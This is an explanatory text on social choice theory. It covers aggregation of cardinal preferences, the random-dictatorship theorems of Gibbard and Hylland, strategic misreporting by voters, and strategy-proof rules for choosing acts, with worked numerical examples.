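Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved Samuelson's conjecture for continuous rules, under which small changes in the members' utilities have small effects on the group's. The theorem applies when there are at least four alternatives. The dictator is a member whose utility the group always adopts, up to scale and zero point.

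Harsanyi's theorem gives a short argument for the conclusion. When a subset contains only two alternatives, a person's preferences between lotteries over it depend only on which of the two they like better. The new condition therefore implies Arrow's, and Arrow's theorem applies to the alternatives themselves. So there is a member, say Ada, whose strict preference between two alternatives is always the group's preference too.

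The group's utility can still differ from Ada's, because Ben might influence the spacing between the options. Suppose the committee's utility is Ada's plus a tenth of Ben's. Flowers are then worth 1.05, vegetables 0.6 and bare soil 0. The committee ranks the three as Ada does, but it is indifferent between vegetables for certain and a 4/7 chance of flowers, whereas Ada is indifferent when the chance is 1/2.

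Suppose there is a fourth alternative, a pond, which Ada values at 1.01 and Ben at −1. Ada's and Ben's preferences between lotteries over the first three haven't changed, so the committee's can't change either. By Harsanyi's theorem, its utility for all four alternatives is a weighted sum of theirs, and only weights in the ratio of ten to one reproduce its old preferences. So it values the pond at 1.01 − 0.1 = 0.91, which is less than it values flowers, although Ada prefers the pond. This contradicts Arrow's theorem. If Ben's weight were a thousandth, a pond that he valued at −100 would lead to the same contradiction. His weight must therefore be 0. The same argument works for a larger group, with a fourth alternative that everyone except Ada detests.

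If there are only three alternatives, the committee can always give Ben some weight, as long as that weight is too small to change Ada's order and falls to 0 whenever she is indifferent between two alternatives.

Schmeidler and Kalai also report that the conjecture is false without continuity. The argument with the pond doesn't use continuity, but it assumes that independence applies to subsets of every size, that weak Pareto applies to all lotteries, and that the rule depends only on preferences, so rescaling someone's utilities never matters. A discontinuous rule without a dictator must therefore break one of these assumptions. Hylland's short comment on the theorem, *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1980), discusses invariance to rescaling and a counterexample, among other subjects. It is separate from his article with Zeckhauser and his unpublished theorem about voting.

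### Giving up independence or continuity

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to give up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that anyone who wants to compare people's preferences by strength has to violate it. To find out whether Ada prefers flowers to vegetables more strongly than Ben prefers vegetables to flowers, we have to see how each of them ranks the two against other things, such as bare soil. They prove that only one rule satisfies their weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, and it adds up utilities on a 0-to-1 scale, as Brandl's rule does. But the conditions have to be weakened enough. Dhillon and Mertens (1997), in *An impossibility theorem with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences*, reached another impossibility by combining the Pareto principle with a version of Maskin monotonicity, which says roughly that a chosen alternative stays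 chosen if nobody comes to like anything else better relative to it.

Coulhon and Mongin's utilitarian rule avoids a dictator in a different way. It treats the members' utility numbers as meaningful in themselves, so doubling all of Ada's utilities can change what the group prefers, even though it doesn't change any of her preferences.

According to *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, even without independence, no continuous rule for finitely many alternatives can treat members alike and also adopt any preferences they all share. We can see why with two people, Ada and Ben, and three alternatives, if we set aside complete indifference. Up to scale and zero point, a person's utilities for three alternatives amount to a direction in a plane, so the possible preferences form a circle. Suppose Ben's preferences stay fixed while Ada's move once around the circle. The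 group's preferences also move continuously and end where they began, so they go around some whole number of times, k. If the rule treats the two alike, moving Ben's preferences once around also takes the group around k times, and moving both together takes it around 2k times. But when they move together they always agree, so the group must adopt their shared preferences and go around exactly once. Then 2k would have to equal 1, which is impossible for a whole number k. A dictatorship avoids the problem because the group goes around once with the dictator and not at all with the other person.

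The rule that adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 treats people alike and respects unanimity, so it must be discontinuous somewhere. This happens when tastes are exactly opposed. If Ada values three alternatives at 1, 0.5 and 0 and Ben values them at 0, 0.5 and 1, every total is 1. If either of them then raises the middle number slightly, the middle alternative becomes the group's best, and if either lowers it slightly, it becomes the worst.

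### When voters can lie

People can also misreport the utilities that a utility-based rule relies on. Suppose Vera and Will must choose between a, b and c, and the option with the highest total utility wins.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Will | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total if Vera reports 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

If both are honest, b wins and Vera gets 0.4. If she claims that b is worthless to her, a and c tie. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to her, so she does better by lying.

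A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had shown independently in the 1970s that without chance, a strategy-proof rule must either have a dictator or restrict the result to two alternatives. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, then allowed the result to be a lottery. Voters submit rankings without ties, and the rule assigns each alternative a probability of winning. Some strategy-proof rules of this kind are easy to describe:

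- Draw one ballot at random and choose the alternative at the top of it.
- Draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or allows only two alternatives to ever win. He calls any such mixture "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

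The proof relies on the fact that a voter who swaps two neighbouring alternatives on their ballot can only shift probability between those two. A voter who values their three favourites at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0 cares almost entirely about the total probability of the three. If reordering them on the ballot raised that total, the voter would reorder them whatever their true order. So swapping the second and third can't change the total for the top three, and by similar reasoning it can't change the probability of the first or of any alternative further down.

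Suppose the rule must also give no chance to an alternative if everyone prefers some other one. With at least three alternatives, this rules out the mixtures that include a vote between a fixed pair, because everyone might prefer a third alternative to both. Only random dictatorships remain. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

### Hylland's voting theorem

Gibbard's ballots contain only rankings, so Vera can't report that she likes b almost as much as a. Hylland proved in 1980 that even when voters can report their utilities, a strategy-proof rule that always picks a unanimous favourite is still a random dictatorship. This was harder to prove because changing the utility reported for one alternative could in principle alter the chances of all of them, so Gibbard's argument about swaps doesn't apply.

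Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof than Hylland's. For two voters, it starts with cases where one voter is almost indifferent between both voters' favourites. Suppose Vera's favourite is a and Will's is c, which he values at 1, but he values a at nearly 1 and every other option at clearly less. If Will reported a as his favourite, both ballots would agree and a would be certain to win. An honest ballot must therefore also be worth nearly 1 to him, so almost all the probability must go to a and c.

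The rule's split of the probability between a and c can't depend on Vera's other utilities, because she would then report whichever utilities gave a the largest share. Similar comparisons show that the split is the same for every other pair of favourites, and also when Vera is the one who is almost indifferent. So in all these cases, Vera's favourite gets a probability close to a fixed number λ, and Will's gets close to 1 − λ.

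Suppose a compromise, b, has some chance of winning when Vera's favourite is a and Will's is c. Strategy-proofness implies that raising a voter's utility for b can't reduce b's chance of winning. So if we raise both voters' utilities for b to nearly 1, b will still have some chance. Let P(a), P(b) and P(c) be the probabilities of winning in this new case.

Suppose we replace Vera with a voter whose favourite is b and who values c at 0 and everything else at nearly 1. This voter cares almost only about avoiding c. Since Will is almost indifferent between b and c, this voter's honest ballot leads to c with probability 1 − λ. Submitting Vera's ballot instead would lead to c with probability P(c). Because the rule is strategy-proof, lying can't help, so P(c) must be at least 1 − λ. In the same way, replacing Will with a voter who cares almost only about avoiding a shows that P(a) must be at least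 λ. These two lower bounds add up to 1, so b has probability 0.

So only the voters' favourites can win. Vera can secure a probability of nearly λ for her favourite by pretending to be almost indifferent between the two favourites, and Will can secure nearly 1 − λ for his in the same way. These must therefore be the favourites' exact chances in every profile. For more voters, Dutta and colleagues first treat two of them as one voter who submits two identical ballots. If the theorem holds for the smaller group, that pair has a fixed share of the probability, and the two-voter result shows how to divide it between them.

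### Voters who can't make fine distinctions

The proof relies on voters who are almost indifferent. Dutta and colleagues therefore consider people who can't discern very small differences, so that any two unequal utilities differ by at least some fixed amount η. The theorem then fails. Their counterexample has two voters and three alternatives. If the voters have different favourites, each favourite wins with probability 1/2, unless the voters rank the alternatives in opposite orders and both value the middle one at 1/2 or more. In that case, with η = 1/8, the middle alternative can win with probability 1/9 and each favourite with probability 4/9.

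The middle alternative's share can't be more than 1/9, because a voter could then gain by lying. Suppose Vera values c at 1, a at 7/8 and b at 0. Will ranks b first, c second and a last, and values c at 1/2 or more. Both prefer c to a, so an honest vote leads to an even chance of b or c, which is worth 1/2 to Vera. If she pretends that a is her favourite and c a close second, c becomes the middle alternative in two opposite rankings. She then gets 4/9 × 7/8 + 1/9, which is also 1/2, so she would gain by lying if c's share were any larger.

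For any η, the largest possible share in this example is η/(1 + η), which shrinks to zero with η. Dutta and colleagues prove a general version of this for any sequence of strategy-proof rules that respect unanimous favourites, with η shrinking to zero. Wherever the rules' results converge, they converge to those of a random dictatorship.

### What a random dictatorship wastes

A random dictatorship that gives every voter the same chance treats everyone alike, never picks an alternative that everyone likes less than another, and gives nobody a reason to lie. But it can't choose a good compromise. Suppose Vera values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, and Will values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Choosing one of the two at random as dictator gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while b would give both 0.9.

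The loss can be much larger with more voters. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but the same second choice. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the second choice at 0.9 and the other voters' favourites at 0, choosing a random voter's favourite is worth 0.001 to each of them, because the second choice never wins.

Gibbard uses compromises of this kind to show that the group must have a plain dictator if it must also never pick a lottery when everyone prefers another one. Suppose a random dictatorship draws Vera with probability λ, strictly between 0 and 1. We can choose utilities so that b is worth slightly more than λ to Vera and slightly more than 1 − λ to Will. Both then prefer getting b for certain to the draw. Only a random dictatorship that always draws the same person avoids this problem. Gibbard proved this for ballots with rankings,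 and Hylland's theorem extends it to ballots with utilities.

### Honesty on average

Strategy-proofness is demanding because it requires an honest ballot to be each voter's best choice whatever the other ballots contain. Voters usually don't know the other ballots, so we might require only that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest. Economists call this weaker condition *Bayesian incentive compatibility*.

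Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, combine Bayesian incentive compatibility with efficiency judged before people know their own utilities. A rule is efficient in this sense if no other rule would give some people a higher average payoff without giving anyone a lower one. This lets people trade influence between occasions, so someone might accept losing votes on matters they hardly care about in return for winning when a lot is at stake. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that a rule meets both conditions only if it has a dictator, even with only two alternatives. They assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that every combination of them is possible, but they allow any correlation between different people's payoffs.

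The first step is similar to the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. The average payoffs that the available rules can produce form a convex set, so an efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of people's payoffs with fixed weights. If there is no dictator, at least two people have positive weights, and one of them has at most half the total. Even the most extreme report cannot guarantee this person their preferred outcome, so on average they always gain by reporting 1 for their best alternative and 0 for their worst.

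For example, suppose Vera gets 0.6 from x and 0.5 from y, while Will gets 0.2 from x and 0.9 from y. With equal weights and honest reports, y wins by 1.4 to 0.8. If Vera reports 1 and 0, x wins by 1.2 to 0.9. She gains 0.1 and Will loses 0.7. If everyone exaggerates like this, the reports no longer show who cares more, and an efficient rule needs that information.

Utilities can still be useful. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a 2017 result by Kim that some incentive-compatible rules achieve a higher total payoff than any rule based only on rankings. They also cite Jackson and Sonnenschein, who showed in 2007 that a group facing many independent copies of the same decision can come close to full efficiency by linking them. Linking limits how often each person can report a strong preference, so exaggerating about one decision leaves them with less influence over others.

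### Honesty for some voters only

A group might also require honesty only from voters with certain kinds of utilities. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Patrick Lederer examines which rules this makes possible when ballots contain only rankings. One of them chooses an alternative for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a voter at random and chooses their favourite. It is strategy-proof for voters whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last.

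Suppose there are ten voters and k is 1. Eight rank a first, one ranks c first, and Vera's favourite is b. If she votes honestly, a wins with probability 0.8, and b and c each win with probability 0.1. If she ranks a first instead, nine voters agree and a is certain to win. Lying therefore moves a probability of 0.1 from b to a and another 0.1 from c to a. If she values b at 1, a at 0.4 and c at 0, she loses 0.06 in expected utility from the first shift and gains 0.04 from the second, so she votes honestly. If she values a at 0.9 instead, she loses 0.01 and gains 0.09, so she lies.

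Lederer proves that this pattern is general. If some voters may be almost indifferent between their two favourites, a strategy-proof rule that never picks a unanimously worse alternative can't guarantee an alternative a probability much higher than its share of first places. So a group can avoid most of the randomness only when voters strongly prefer their favourites, which is when a compromise helps them least. Lederer also proves that, with four or more alternatives, no strategy-proof rule always chooses an alternative that beats each of the others in a majority vote when one exists. This holds even if each ranking allows only one type of utility, provided that the set of types treats the alternatives symmetrically.

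### Voters with several favourites

Hylland's theorem, as Dutta and colleagues prove it, assumes that every voter has a single favourite. Without that assumption, a rule that draws a voter at random must also specify what happens when that voter has several favourites. Gibbard describes a *serial dictatorship*, in which a dictator narrows the options to his favourites and a "prime henchman" chooses among them. It is strategy-proof, but it isn't a mixture of the kind in Gibbard's theorem, because the henchman's ballot sometimes affects the outcome.

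Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, credit Hylland and Nandeibam with the general result that reasonable strategy-proof rules must be *weak* random dictatorships. Each voter still has a fixed chance of being selected, and one of the selected voter's favourites wins, but other voters' ballots may affect which one. Not every weak random dictatorship is strategy-proof. For example, if a rule broke Vera's ties by choosing whichever of her favourites Will ranked lowest, Will would have a reason to reverse his ranking.

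A natural method is to draw the voters in random order and let each in turn narrow the list of options to their favourites among what remains. This is strategy-proof, but it can miss improvements that a random dictatorship would not miss when each voter has a single favourite, as Brandl and colleagues show in an example with four voters.

| Voter | First choice | Next | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
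| 1 | a or c | b | d | |
| 2 | b or d | a | c | |
| 3 | a | d | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a | d |

If voter 1 comes first and voter 4 second, which has probability 1/12, c wins because voter 4 prefers c to a. If voter 2 comes first and voter 3 second, which also has probability 1/12, d wins. In all other orders the winner is a or b, each with probability 5/12 overall. But all four voters would prefer an even chance of a or b to this lottery, whatever their exact utilities. For example, voter 1 has an even chance of a favourite under both lotteries, but risks getting d only under the first.

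They prove that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no extension of the equal-chance random dictatorship that treats voters alike and alternatives alike can both avoid such waste and prevent voters from gaining by lying. This holds even if a lie counts as a gain only when it helps the voter whatever their exact utilities.

### Choosing acts when beliefs differ too

In all these voting theorems, the chances are known. If voters also disagree about how likely each state is, a rule can use their reported probabilities and utilities to choose an act. Bahel and Sprumont (2017), in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, find all the strategy-proof rules of this kind that never give an outcome in any state if there is another outcome that everyone prefers. They assume at least three outcomes and finitely many states, and that no voter is indifferent between any two acts.

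The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because SEU maximisers can't rank acts in just any order. With two states and three outcomes there are nine acts, which can be ranked without ties in 362,880 ways, but only 96 of these rankings fit the SEU formula. This leaves some room for rules without a dictator.

Bahel and Sprumont prove that in every state, the outcome must be some voter's favourite. If Vera values a, b and c at 1, 0.99 and 0, and Will values them at 0, 0.99 and 1, the group can't choose b in any state. The rule must also assign each state to a voter without using anyone's utilities. It can use their beliefs, though, unlike a random dictatorship, where the chances are fixed.

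In one type of rule, a voter chooses an event from a fixed menu and gets their favourite outcome if it happens, while a second voter gets theirs otherwise. Suppose a summer can be hot, mild or wet. Ada could choose the two kinds of summer she thinks most likely and get her favourite outcome in either of those, and Ben would get his in the third.

In another type, two voters start with one event each and exchange them if each thinks the other's is more likely. Suppose the garden committee initially gives wet summers to Ada and dry ones to Ben. Each thinks the other's kind of summer is more likely, so they exchange, and the garden gets the result of the meadow mix. Neither can gain by lying. If Ada claimed to expect a wet summer, there would be no exchange, and she would get the result of the kitchen mix, which she values at 0.6 instead of 0.9.

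Every rule that meets Bahel and Sprumont's conditions divides the states into fixed blocks. In each block, it either uses one of these two methods with some pair of voters or divides the block's states among the voters in a fixed way. Different blocks can use different pairs, so everyone in a large group can influence the choice.

These rules don't give the group a probability or a utility, so they don't conflict with Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, even though everyone's beliefs can count. The exchange between Ada and Ben also shows how a rule can make use of disagreement about the weather, although their agreement on the result is spurious. But unless one person gets every state, the rule will sometimes choose an act when everyone would prefer another. For example, if the committee could plant a herb bed that Ada and Ben both valued at 0.99, both would prefer it to the meadow mix, but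 no rule of this kind could choose it while they had different favourites.
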